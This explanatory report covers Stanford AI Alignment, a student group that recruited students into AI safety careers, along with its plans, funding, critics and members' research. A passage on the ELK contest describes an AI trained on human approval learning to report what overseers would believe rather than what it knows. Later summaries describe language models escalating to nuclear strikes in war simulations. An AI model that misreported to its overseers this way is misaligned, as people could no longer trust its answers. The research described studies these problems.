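# Stanford AI Alignment: what the student group's organizers reported, 2022–2024

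## What was Stanford AI Alignment, and why did it split from the effective altruism club?

Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA, pronounced "sigh-uhh") is a Stanford University student group that tries to get students working to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. Organizers of the university's effective altruism club started it in the spring of 2022. On its page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, the group describes its mission as moving students into high-impact careers in AI safety, building a community around the subject at Stanford, and doing its own research. Most of this is field-building, which means bringing people into a research or policy field and supporting them there, rather than doing the work oneself.

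SAIA used "AI alignment" more broadly than the narrow technical sense the phrase often has, which is getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. Gabriel Mukobi, the group's best-known organizer, published its plan, *The Tree of Life*, in July 2022. In it, he defined alignment to include governance, strategy and any other work that directly reduces existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

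Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find out what helps others most and then do it. In its early years, that often meant persuading graduates to take well-paid jobs and give the money away, for instance to buy mosquito nets. Over time, AI became a higher priority for the movement, according to a 2023 Washington Post article reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News. Campus clubs are one of the main ways the movement finds people, and students usually join a club through an "intro fellowship", a discussion course in which small groups read set texts for several weeks and talk them over with a facilitator. Stanford EA's current version lasts seven weeks, with two hours of reading and one hour of discussion each week.

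AI safety organizers kept the format but changed the readings. Their standard syllabus in 2022 was AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), which Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, had first put together in January 2021. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Groups of four to six met weekly for an hour and a half, after about two and a half hours of reading and exercises. Participants didn't need a background in machine learning.

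Mukobi came to AI through the EA club. He was a sophomore on a gap year, mostly concerned with animal welfare and meat alternatives, when he first heard that AI might wipe out humanity, and according to the Anchorage Daily News reprint he found it hard to believe. He then joined Stanford EA, and by 2022 he found the warnings more convincing. His EA Forum profile listed him as co-president of both Stanford EA and SAIA, and he later led SAIA as a master's student. He wrote on his home page that he founded the group, but in his 2022 account the EA organizers decided together to split off an AI group, and he then wanted something much bigger than they had first planned.

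### What the EA club had learned about AI events

Stanford EA drifted towards AI over the year before the split. It invited more AI guests to its open Monday dinners and held a "binge party" of Rob Miles's YouTube videos on AI safety. It organized what Mukobi counted as one and a half retreats on alignment, and in the spring it ran an AGISF reading group on technical alignment.

The club spent another weekend on a research contest about "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. An AI system may know things that the people overseeing it cannot see, so they would want to train it to answer questions honestly. But people can only reward answers that look right to them. A system trained that way might learn to report what a human would believe instead of what it knows, and it would give the same answers as an honest system wherever humans could check. Entrants had to propose a training method that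 would produce the honest system. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit behind the contest, received 197 proposals in January and February 2022. It paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. The contest suited a student club because entrants needed only an idea, not a laboratory, and many newcomers used ELK to find out whether theoretical research was for them.

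Mukobi was encouraged that many people the organizers had never met came to the Monday dinners because a cold email to a mailing list had advertised an AI speaker. He was also encouraged that the club's core members grew more interested in alignment and asked for more such events.

The same year also exposed problems. Mukobi reasoned that EA outreach must have been missing interested students, since so many of them were strangers. Some of the dinner guests who cared about alignment had heard of the club's intro fellowship and decided not to apply. Core members who had become convinced that AI was the most pressing problem often didn't know what to do next and felt they lacked the skills or opportunities to contribute. Other members sometimes felt that Stanford EA was only about AI.

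These observations only partly support the case for a separate group. The dinners are good evidence that AI as a topic drew students whom Stanford EA was not otherwise reaching, although Mukobi gave no attendance figures, so it is unclear how many strangers "many" meant. They are weak evidence that the EA name kept people away, because the dinners were Stanford EA's own events and these students still came. The students who knew about the fellowship and passed on it are better evidence of that, but Mukobi did not report their reasons, and a full timetable would explain their choice about as well as a distaste for EA.

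The complaint about room for other causes is a more direct argument for the split. An EA club is supposed to teach cause prioritization, which means comparing problems such as global poverty, animal welfare and pandemics before choosing one. That is hard to do credibly if most of the guests come to talk about the same cause. Moving the AI events elsewhere would help whether or not any new students joined.

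Outreach had already convinced some members, but they had trouble getting started, a separate problem that a new name would not solve. They needed mentors, practice and help finding positions, and the later stages of Mukobi's four-phase plan consist largely of such support.

### The split and the name

The organizers' first idea was to run most of the existing AI activities under a new group. Stanford EA could then go back to comparing causes, and the new group could approach students without any direct association with EA. Mukobi assumed that people don't need an EA mindset to work on alignment, and that many students who would be good at the work are a poor fit for EA or find parts of it off-putting. He still wanted to select for some altruism and sense of responsibility, because a group that taught AI skills to people with no interest in safety could end up speeding up AI development.

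The two groups stayed close. They shared a co-president, and Stanford EA referred students from its intro fellowship who were interested in AI. Mukobi also thought EA groups could take over some of the organizing work, and he was wary of recommending his plan to newer communities that lacked an established EA group or at least four part-time alignment organizers. So the groups separated mostly in their programming and public image. Other universities' experience bears on whether even that much separation was wise.

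Mukobi chose "alignment" for the student group's name to mark its concern with long-term and catastrophic risks, and to avoid confusion with the Stanford Center for AI Safety, an existing research center. The events page *Center of AI Safety (SAFE)* describes that center's mission as developing "rigorous techniques for building safe and trustworthy AI systems" and so helping society adopt them. Mukobi still hoped that SAIA could become a child organization of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a program of faculty and students working on threats to human survival, or even of the Center for AI Safety, and inherit some of their reputation and connections.

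He probably got what he wanted from SERI. According to the Anchorage Daily News reprint, SERI was sponsoring a student AI safety group by 2023. The article doesn't name the group in that passage, but SAIA is the only Stanford AI safety club it mentions.

### Few groups to learn from

Mukobi wrote that his plan was heavily inspired by similar ones from Michael Chen of Effective Altruism at Georgia Tech and Alexander Davies of the Harvard AI Safety Team, and that they should get the credit for whatever worked.

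In mid-2022 Chen knew of only 16 university groups with significant AI safety activities, while more than 80 universities had an EA group. Most of the 16 were EA clubs that had added an AI program, so a separately named group like SAIA was unusual. Stanford was already on the list, under SERI's name. By November Chen's estimate had risen to about 30 groups.

The most encouraging numbers came from Georgia Tech. Its EA club, which was less than a year old, took 33 participants through the AGISF technical course between February and April 2022. About 30 of them had had no previous contact with the club, and about 15 planned afterwards to work in AI safety. The organizers reported only stated plans, not careers, and had no comparison group. But the course reached well beyond the club's existing members under an EA club's name, which somewhat complicates the argument for dropping that name.

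According to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022), Davies's group was about three months old and had more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. The Harvard organizers favored a separate group because it could have a more focused mission, pitch itself differently, and include people with more varied motives. They wanted students to find safety research interesting as well as important, so they centered meetings on research papers and limited general discussion of existential risk. They attributed much of their success to a full semester of earlier outreach on existential risk, including reading groups and weekly dinners, which gave them interested people to invite. Stanford's AI dinners and spring reading group had helped SAIA in a similar way.

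### Where the money came from

Most of the money for student groups like this came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped start. It funded existential risk work at Stanford well before SAIA existed. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, who had studied nuclear war and climate change, taught a course, "Preventing Human Extinction". Open Philanthropy's grant notice *Stanford University* records $250,000 in December 2019 for them to expand their teaching into student research and a speaker series. SERI launched on 15 May 2020, according to the EA Forum entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*.

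In January 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant of $1.5 million over two years for SERI's student fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support. The Washington Post described more than $1.5 million in grants as money to launch SERI, but most of it arrived about eight months after the launch. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* notice lists a later gift of $630,000 for general support but doesn't date it. All of this money went to a faculty-led program, and none of the three notices mentions SAIA.

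Student organizers could apply for money of their own through the University Organizer Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy launched in mid-2022, at about the time Mukobi published his plan. The fellowship became well known through the figures in the Washington Post article. According to the Anchorage Daily News reprint, undergraduate leaders could receive as much as $80,000 a year plus $14,500 for health insurance, with up to $100,000 a year for group expenses.

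An employee of Open Philanthropy replied on the EA Forum that these figures were maximums and that few people came near them. The $80,000 was a full-time rate, which a student might get by taking a gap year to organize in an expensive city, and most grants to organizers were much lower. Nearly all groups had budgets far below $100,000. As a typical example, the employee cited an American group whose costs were about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat, or $7,500 in all. The article had also put spending on a "pipeline of talent" against rogue AI at nearly half a billion dollars. The employee said this was roughly everything the funder had spent on AI in eight years, and that less than 5 percent of it, or under $25 million, had gone to student groups, courses and similar projects.

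The funder's published terms mostly support its reply, though it had an obvious interest in making the sums look modest. On an early version of its fellowship page, Open Philanthropy offered full-time undergraduates in the United States $45,000 to $80,000 a year, with proportionally less for part-timers, and listed common group expenses of $2,000 to $40,000. On a later version, it quoted part-time undergraduates $21 to $27 an hour and said that most grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less. At 15 hours a week for a 30-week academic year, that comes to about $9,500 to $12,000, which is good pay for running a student club but far less than $80,000.

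Open Philanthropy put the fellowship's grants for 2022 to 2024 at about $5.87 million across more than a hundred universities and cities, or roughly $50,000 per place over the whole period. Stanford University is listed, but its entry names neither a group nor a person. Because the fellowship also supported EA and rationality clubs, the money may have gone to SAIA's organizers, to Stanford EA's, or to both. The Post's reporter counted Mukobi among the new student leaders but did not report that he held the fellowship. In his plan, Mukobi expected to spend money on food, books, guests' travel, and pay for organizers and facilitators. He thought the total was well within the range of a standard grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a separate source of money for EA projects.

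## How did the group plan to move students into AI safety careers?

Mukobi wrote his plan before SAIA's first full academic year, so it describes what he intended. He acknowledged in *The Tree of Life* that organizers had properly tested only the reading groups, at other universities, and the advising and accountability methods, at Stanford EA. He called most of the rest educated guesses, and in June 2023 he added a note that the group had since diverged significantly from the plan.

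### Seven assumptions

Mukobi listed the assumptions behind the plan and noted that people who disagreed with them might want a different one.

1. AI alignment is short of talented people, and adding more of them would improve the world.
2. Universities have many students who would suit the work, in operations, security and governance as well as research.
3. Many of those students don't do it simply because they have never come across it.
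4. EA groups are not the best way to reach them.
5. Many students who already care lack skills, confidence or a mentor, and career guides, regular support and simple accountability would help them a lot.
6. One-on-one meetings with someone engaged in the field are a good way to guide a student's career.
7. People get more done when they work on similar things together and announce specific goals to each other.

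The argument depends mostly on the first, third and fifth claims. The second is easy to accept at Stanford. The fourth only determines which club should do the outreach, and organizers could replace the methods in the last two if they didn't work. But wide outreach achieves little if students would have heard about AI risk anyway, and the support adds little if those who care can already find their own way into the field.

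A field can be short of particular skills and still have no jobs for most of the people who want to join, which complicates the first assumption. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, a net gain of roughly 230 a year. Some of that gain comes from counting more organizations the second time. If each of the 30 or so university groups in Michael Chen's November 2022 estimate had placed ten students a year, they would have supplied 300 people a year, more than the field's net growth. People leaving the field free up some jobs, new recruits sometimes start organizations, and Mukobi expected the field to absorb more people within four years. But he also invited other universities to copy the plan, which could work at one university and still fail if thirty tried it.

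### From the first email to a job

Mukobi drew the plan as a tree with soil, roots, trunk and branches. The soil was outreach, which was meant to be as broad as possible. Besides taking referrals from Stanford EA, SAIA would email school-wide lists and clubs for AI, policy and entrepreneurship, contact students who were already doing research, and ask professors for a few minutes at the start of a class. In a draft invitation, Mukobi told students that transformative AI might arrive in their lifetimes, that a lot of evidence suggested it would go badly by default, and that the field needed them. He also promised free food and books. He wanted to send the invitation very early in the term, before students had filled their schedules.

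The introductory session would last about an hour. Organizers would show a talk of about 20 minutes, lead a discussion, describe the range of skills the field needed, and ask everyone to sign up for a reading group on the spot.

The reading group would teach the arguments in more depth and let students find out whether they wanted a career in AI safety. Most would take the AGISF technical course, while policy students would take its governance counterpart. Students who had already read a lot and planned to work on alignment could skip the reading group. Mukobi expected many participants to leave at this stage. He didn't mind if they had decided the work wasn't for them, but he wanted to avoid losing promising students because they felt out of place, got busy or bored, or forgot the reading. So organizers would group students with similar backgrounds and send reminders a day or two before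 each meeting. Participants would each write a question next to their name in a shared spreadsheet, where the rest of the group could see who had done the reading.

Commenting on another group's plan for more independent study, Mukobi said he valued that in the usual format a newcomer talks to a facilitator on the first day and then every week, with only one to three hours of reading in between. He worried that without this contact some good students would drop out.

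Students would become core members if they finished the reading group, were still interested and seemed promising to the organizers. From then on, SAIA would try to keep them instead of filtering them. Mukobi promised core members that the group would "do everything we can to get you an impactful job in AI alignment".

Members would meet one-on-one with an organizer or someone working in the field every week, fortnight or month. The central commitment was a weekly coworking session, where members would work and tell the others what they planned to do. Organizers would also recommend Stanford courses, form study groups around them, and run invite-only workshops and retreats. Mukobi wanted members to do useful work while still students, for instance by publishing safety experiments or policy research.

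Mukobi relied largely on published career guides for the training itself, and he wrote one of his own, partly to work out how he would support SAIA's students. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* divides the path to a research engineering job into seven levels. A student starts with the arguments about AI risk, then learns Python, machine learning, deep learning and transformers (the architecture behind today's language models). At level six, the student reimplements the key results of at least five research papers, and at level seven, the student designs original experiments.

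Mukobi guessed that each level would take 100 to 200 hours, or 700 to 1,400 hours in all. At ten hours a week without breaks, that is 16 to 32 months. A student who studied only during a 30-week academic year would need between two and five years. The guess was probably low. Mukobi changed the wording to "at least" 100 to 200 hours after a reader objected. He also dropped a figure of 10 to 20 hours per paper after another reader pointed out that DeepMind would consider interviewing engineers who needed a few hundred hours. Five papers at 200 hours each would take 1,000 hours by themselves. Mukobi told his readers that he was not yet a research engineer, and he had not done everything he listed.

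A first-year student could plausibly finish the guide before graduating, but a junior who came to the introductory session probably couldn't. Mukobi also warned that the guide would be extremely difficult to follow alone and urged readers to find a mentor and people to study with. The one-on-ones and coworking sessions would provide both.

The branches were a network of alumni and professionals. Members who left for jobs would come back as mentors and guests and tell students about openings. A new group has no alumni, so in its first years SAIA would have to find most of these people elsewhere.

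### How many organizers it would take

Mukobi estimated how many students one organizer could support by working ten hours a week. The organizer would spend 4 hours on two reading groups of eight students, 2.5 hours on five half-hour one-on-ones, and 3.5 hours on one event. One organizer could support 16 reading group participants and 5 core members this way, and four organizers could support 64 participants and 20 core members.

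The number of core members the organizers could support depends on how often each member has a one-on-one. The same 2.5 hours cover ten core members per organizer, or 40 for the group, if they meet fortnightly, and about 80 for the group if they meet monthly. SAIA would soon have needed to space out the meetings, because participants leave the reading group after a term while core members may stay for years. If a third of the 64 participants became core members, about 21 people would join each quarter, filling the weekly slots after one quarter and the fortnightly slots after two. From then on, organizers would have to meet people less often, select more strictly or find outside mentors.

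The estimate also includes no hours for preparing the introductory session and reading groups before each term, although Mukobi wrote that most of the critical work happens then. It leaves out applying for grants, planning retreats, training facilitators and finding successors. It allows two hours per reading group, and a standard AGISF meeting takes 90 minutes, which leaves 30 minutes for all the preparation and reminders.

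Eight participants per group is also more than AGISF's standard of four to six. Mukobi told another university's organizers that ten per group felt like a lot and might have contributed to their dropout rate. With six per group, four organizers could support 48 participants instead of 64. However, four events a week, one per organizer, was probably more than SAIA needed. Cutting two events would free seven hours for the missing tasks, though that would likely not be enough at the start of term.

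Mukobi suggested that paid operations staff or professionals could take over some of the work. He was right to worry about the workload, as the career advice organization 80,000 Hours warns in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that university groups can "easily fall apart without strong organisers".

One commenter asked whether organizing would hold back the students closest to doing useful research. Mukobi replied that organizers would learn a lot by leading discussions and joining research projects with members. He thought field-building was more valuable at the time than it would be closer to AGI, and more valuable during university than afterward. The organizers also didn't have to be the most advanced students, since some people wanted to help but didn't think direct work suited them.

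*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a Coefficient Giving staff member, similarly argues that someone who gets an equally talented friend to spend a career in the field almost doubles their own lifetime impact. The effect depends on how good the organizer's own work would have been and how easily they can persuade people of similar ability.

Organizing and learning seem to overlap little, judging by Mukobi's numbers. An organizer spends ten hours a week on introductory discussions, career conversations and events, which involve almost none of the programming and machine learning that fill most of his guide. Following the guide takes another ten hours a week, so an organizer who wanted to become a research engineer would have to find 20 hours a week on top of classes, or postpone either organizing or the guide.

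Another commenter worried about students who discovered the group halfway through a term. Mukobi, posting as GabeM, agreed that this would happen, as it had at other Stanford clubs. He would offer them a place in the next reading group and, until then, one-on-ones, readings and invitations to meet guest speakers. Someone who had already read a bit might join a group partway through the year. Stanford's quarters last only ten weeks, and he thought the delay might matter little compared with the time a student needs for courses and research. His point about the delay is fair, but a student who is keen in week four may lose interest or sign up for something else before the next quarter. The one-on-ones that might prevent this use the same five weekly slots.

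### Counting the students who changed course

Mukobi's main measure of success was the number of students SAIA steered into impactful alignment work who would otherwise have done something else. He thought maximizing that number alone was probably a bad strategy, so he also wanted to judge how skilled and effective the students were after graduating, what sense of community the group had built, and what other students and AI professors thought of SAIA.

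SAIA's effect on students' careers can't be observed directly. The group meant to choose core members for their interest and promise, and some would arrive already planning to work on alignment. Many members could therefore enter the field even if the club did nothing for them. To estimate its own effect, SAIA would need to know what students had planned before joining and, ideally, what happened to similar students who never joined. Mukobi wanted only a name and an email address on the sign-up form, but adding a question about career plans would have given him at least a baseline.

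In 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 82 of 329 respondents, or 25 percent, named a university group among their top four influences without prompting, more than named any other influence. This is decent evidence that student groups, including EA clubs, can change careers. It doesn't show how often they do, because the survey left out students who attended a group and then went into unrelated work. Open Philanthropy also found some respondents through organizations it funded, and people may have been more likely to mention its grantees because they knew who was running the survey.

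### A few exceptional people or many good ones?

Mukobi anticipated the objection that alignment needs a few exceptional people more than many good ones. He replied that wide outreach is a way to find the exceptional ones. If a small share of people do most of the valuable work, reaching more students should turn up more of those people.

Wider outreach can find more outstanding students even if it lowers the average. Suppose 100 students would come through an EA club and 2 percent of them, or two people, could do outstanding work. If wider outreach adds 1,000 students and the rate among them is only 0.5 percent, it adds five more. But SAIA had room for 64 students in its reading groups and 20 in weekly one-on-ones, so it would have to pick out those seven from 1,100. Self-selection would help. In a comment on recruiting for EA at different universities, Mukobi pointed out that outreach "isn't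 random sampling", because it appeals to people with certain aptitudes. By the same reasoning, though, some of the best candidates would have responded to a much narrower invitation.

Mukobi thought the crux was whether exceptional people find alignment on their own. He believed that not all of them do, especially those suited to work other than technical research, and that governance, security and operations could use many good people anyway. This is a strong argument for sending more emails, which take almost no time per student, but a weaker one for spending 16 organizer-hours a week on reading groups when a few members are already keen and short of mentoring.

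### Graduates who make AI more powerful

To avoid speeding up AI development, Mukobi planned to offer technical training only after the reading group had identified safety-minded students, and to discuss the risks of particular jobs in one-on-ones. He could do little more, because levels two to five of his guide teach general programming and machine learning, which are as useful to a company racing to build AGI as to a safety team.

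He argued that the plan would be worthwhile even if, for every safety researcher, it also produced one capabilities researcher, who would work on making AI more powerful. Far more people already worked on capabilities, so another would make less difference than another safety researcher, and he thought only a small fraction of capabilities research was good enough to bring AGI closer.

A simple model illustrates the first reason. Suppose progress in a field grows with the logarithm of its headcount *N*, so that one more person adds an amount proportional to 1/*N*. If 400 people work on safety and, purely for illustration, 40,000 work on capabilities, a safety recruit speeds up their field 100 times as much as a capabilities recruit speeds up theirs. The trade is then worth making unless a given proportional speed-up in capabilities does more than 100 times as much harm as the same speed-up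 in safety does good.

The weak point in this argument is that a SAIA graduate might not be an average capabilities researcher. The group wanted unusually able students, and it would teach them to take AGI seriously and introduce them to professionals. Those who went into capabilities instead of safety would probably work closer to the frontier than most of the 40,000 researchers in that field.

Mukobi's argument depends on safety being the smaller field, and it has remained so. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical safety staff grew 21 percent a year, while a commenter on it estimated that the capabilities field was growing 30 to 40 percent a year.

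A ratio of one capabilities researcher to every safety researcher also looks too pessimistic for people who get far into the field. MATS, a selective research mentoring program, surveyed its alumni in 2024. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 78 percent of the 72 respondents were working on alignment and one person (1.4 percent) was working on capabilities. Two more alumni who said they worked on capabilities replied too late to be counted. The three job descriptions show how blurred the line is. Two of these alumni worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them also on alignment, and the third was with safety-boosting startups at an incubator. But fewer than half of the alumni answered the survey, and MATS starts with people who already want to do safety research, so a club that recruits from school-wide email lists should expect a worse ratio.

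### Leaving the professors until later

Mukobi wanted to prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to AI professors who didn't share the group's concerns, apart from asking to speak briefly in their classes. He worried about the group's reputation among people who thought alignment wasn't worth working on, and wanted to strengthen it first.

Some evidence supports putting students first. Marius Hobbhahn's *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) drew on conversations with 100 to 200 people, mostly PhD students. Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, and postdocs and professors were often the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful of professors. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field building insights* also found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research.

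Hobbhahn nevertheless recommended having many more of these conversations, because academics teach the next generation, review papers and influence funding. He found that people took him less seriously when he started with human extinction, and were more interested when he started with a technical problem such as interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a model. Mukobi's draft invitation began with the prospect that AI would go badly for the world, so it might well have put professors off, though he could have written them a different one.

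Waiting also had a drawback, since core members would need people to supervise their research. Mukobi told a reporter in 2023 that Stanford lagged behind Berkeley, where younger faculty were working on alignment, according to the Anchorage Daily News reprint. With few sympathetic professors on campus, SAIA had more reason to try to win some over. Mukobi thought the group should perhaps even wait until the divide between alignment and capabilities researchers had narrowed, but that seems unlikely to happen if the two sides aren't talking.

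## What did the organizers report once the programmes were running?

On 15 June 2023, Mukobi wrote in a note at the top of his plan that SAIA had just finished a "quite successful" first academic year but had "diverged significantly" from parts of the plan. He didn't say which parts, but he invited readers to write to him for more detail. Neither he nor the group seems to have published a full retrospective since. Most public information about the programmes comes from a July 2023 Washington Post article, a grant report and some forum comments.

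### The first year's courses

In September 2022, Mukobi emailed Stanford's student mailing lists about a for-credit, student-led seminar on AI safety. He promised "an amazing world free from diseases, poverty, and suffering" if people managed to give AI human values, and warned of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if they didn't. According to the Anchorage Daily News reprint of the Post's article, he offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction.

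The early date, the mailing lists and the free refreshments all follow the plan. The introduction was half as long as he had intended, which left little time for discussion after a 20-minute talk. The plan didn't mention course credit, but it was probably a good addition, because credit gives busy students a stronger reason to keep up with the reading than a reminder does. But some students may have wanted the credit more than the subject, so finishing the seminar is weaker evidence of interest than finishing a voluntary reading group.

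SAIA also put together its own syllabus, "Intro to AI Alignment". Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy recommended it in the EA Forum discussion under *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023). He listed it separately from AGISF, the curriculum Mukobi had meant to use by default. By the spring of 2023, the group was running both introductory and intermediate discussions. In the plan, students went straight from one reading group to core membership, so the intermediate level looks like a change.

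The Post reported that 100 students had completed these discussions by July 2023. That is fairly close to the scale of the plan, which allowed for 64 participants at a time, or 128 over two rounds. The reporter didn't give enrolment, so the 100 could be nearly everyone who started or only half of them. The wording suggests 100 different people, but if the group counted completions and everyone took both levels, there were only 50. The figure also doesn't show what the students did next, although Mukobi's main measure of success was how many of them changed careers because of SAIA.

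That effect would have been hard to measure that year, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the first email and the spring discussions. In March, after the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Mukobi wrote to the mailing lists again, linking to recent warnings from others. In May, he heard students talking about AI safety in the computer science building after Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, left Google to warn about AI. These events must have made recruiting easier, but they also mean that more of SAIA's recruits would have heard the arguments without SAIA.

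The public record doesn't cover the later stages of the plan, where Mukobi had expected to do most of the career support. No figures have appeared for core members, one-on-ones, coworking sessions or job placements. Mukobi told organizers at Harvard and MIT, who had run two retreats with 85 attendees in one semester, that "we'll seek to replicate some of your success at Stanford". He didn't say what he meant to copy, and he wondered whether smaller, more selective retreats would have worked better.

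### Bostrom's book and the group's reputation

SAIA had been giving away copies of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that persuaded many people to take AI risk seriously. In January 2023, a decades-old message by Bostrom resurfaced. In it, he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racist slur in a hypothetical example. The group stopped handing out the book. Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, called the message "sus" but told the Post that he saw it as Bostrom's failure, not the movement's.

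The reporter also noted that Mukobi's September email mentioned neither effective altruism (EA) nor longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Mukobi sent the email four months before Bostrom's message resurfaced, and he had said publicly in July 2022 that he wanted to reach students without the EA association. But the article mentions the omission straight after the Bostrom story and soon after naming Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency founder who had been one of EA's largest donors, so a reader could easily conclude that SAIA was hiding an embarrassing connection. The better criticism is that students who saw only the email wouldn't have known about the connection, though anyone who looked up the plan could read about it.

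The article was less fair about professors. The reporter quoted Mukobi's line that "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", meaning those who didn't share the group's concerns. She left out that he meant this as a temporary policy while the group built its reputation, so the quote reads like a decision to keep experts away for good.

### What the critics said

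Paul Edwards, who helped teach the course on human extinction, was one of the article's main critics. But as Lizka pointed out, he was also one of SERI's two faculty directors, and SERI was probably SAIA's sponsor. He had expected students to worry about AI-powered surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, and was surprised that some cared more about AI becoming as smart as people and destroying them.

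He objected partly to how people in the field check their ideas. They post drafts on forums and revise them in response to comments, which he thought worked a bit like peer review but without vetting by experts. He called it an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Mukobi's career guide, for example, improved this way, but its reviewers were whoever happened to comment. His policy on professors also made it less likely that skeptical academics would see SAIA's material early.

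Edwards also rejected the idea that AI could take over enough computers to end humanity. He said there were too many humans in the loop, and would be for 20 or 30 years. This is partly a prediction about what people will choose to automate, and he didn't explain how he arrived at the number of years. By the time he said this, ChatGPT had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety, though he still considered climate change the bigger threat. His teaching partner, Stephen Luby, had gone further and reordered his AI lessons to emphasize the imminent risks.

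Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had a different complaint about the AI safety movement as a whole. "The conversation is just hijacked," she said. She and other AI ethicists argued that talk of extinction distracted from existing harms, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage and models trained on artists' work without payment.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that present harms deserved a robust response, but that they and the larger risks both came from AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. Gertler added in the forum discussion that people don't usually think worrying about catastrophic sea level rise distracts from today's bad weather, and that some guardrails might help with both kinds of AI harm.

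The common-root argument works for the lending example but not for the one about artists. A lender may well not want its algorithm to discriminate, but a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them has a system that does what the company intended, so better alignment wouldn't help the artists. Even where the two problems share a cause, they can compete for money and attention. Neither side offered evidence in the exchange on whether they did.

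The Post reported no direct answer from Mukobi to Edwards or Gebru. When the reporter told him that some people considered the movement cultish, he said he understood the concerns. Jeff Kaufman, a commenter in the forum discussion, defended the movement more combatively. He thought it was unfair to contrast Edwards's serious risks with the students' "purely hypothetical" one, since anything that might wipe out humanity is hypothetical until it happens.

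### Mukobi's second year

Mukobi finished his bachelor's degree in June 2023 and stayed at Stanford for a master's in computer science. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk, gave him $40,680 towards nine months of tuition starting that September. The money was for his studies in technical AI governance (technical research meant to help people govern AI), not for SAIA.

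As Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explain in the fund's payout report, its managers liked his grades and research internships, and that he had started and led SAIA. Some were skeptical of the research he proposed, and they weren't sure how valuable it was to fund master's degrees. They compared him with graduates of the MATS mentoring program who were near the fund's cutoff, and judged him better than the median MATS graduate at setting his own direction, though he might get less mentoring relevant to alignment.

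Mukobi later told the fund that the grant had let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He had produced several publications and been admitted to four of the six PhD programs he applied to. He graduated in March 2024 instead of June, so he didn't need the whole grant. If the tuition was spread evenly over three quarters, he would have left about a third of it unspent.

This is a good result for one organizer, and it is some evidence against the worry that running a student group would hold back people who could be doing research. But he needed outside money to make the time, and the managers treated SAIA as a sign of his leadership without assessing what the group had achieved for anyone else.

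One version of his forum profile lists him as "Stanford AI Alignment president", but it is undated, so it doesn't show how long he led the group. No public account names a successor or describes a handover. This gap matters because the group's public record depends heavily on one person.

### Did SAIA produce research?

Stanford AI Alignment's forum page lists "excellent research" among the group's aims. The most obvious candidates for such research are three papers on language models that Mukobi co-wrote in 2023 and early 2024.

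*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of the board game Diplomacy to test whether AI systems can cooperate. In the original game, players capture supply centers and only one can win. In the new version, each player earns points every year equal to their supply centers minus their military units, so everyone can gain by disarming as long as nobody attacks. Of the models tested, GPT-4 did best when it played against copies of itself. But one aggressive player could exploit the rest, which kept disarming well after the attacks had begun.

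In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) looked for a simpler way to train chatbots on human preferences. The usual method trains a "reward model" to predict which answers people will like, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's scores. In SuperHF, the chatbot writes 16 answers to a prompt and is trained on the answer that the reward model scores highest, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior. Across many training settings, scores rose in 85 percent of the SuperHF runs and only 15 percent of the reinforcement learning runs, although SuperHF took about six times as long to train. With good settings for both, the two methods were about equally stable. The researchers acknowledged that an easier method would also help people who wanted to train models for harmful purposes.

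In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of the same model in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The nations could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. The researchers cautioned that their prompts had probably affected the results. Their introduction also bears on Edwards's point about humans in the loop. They warned that officials who use an AI system only for advice may come to rely on it so heavily that they approve its proposals with little thought.

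None of this can be credited to SAIA on the available evidence. The authors list universities and research institutes, not SAIA, as their affiliations, and the ERA Fellowship funded Mukobi's work on *Welfare Diplomacy*. SAIA may have helped some of the Stanford authors meet or get started, but nobody has said so publicly.

### A regular Stanford course

Edwards told the Post in 2023 that a new postdoctoral fellow would soon teach a class on alignment in the computer science department. He said it "will be a regular Stanford class" rather than one run by students and outside experts.

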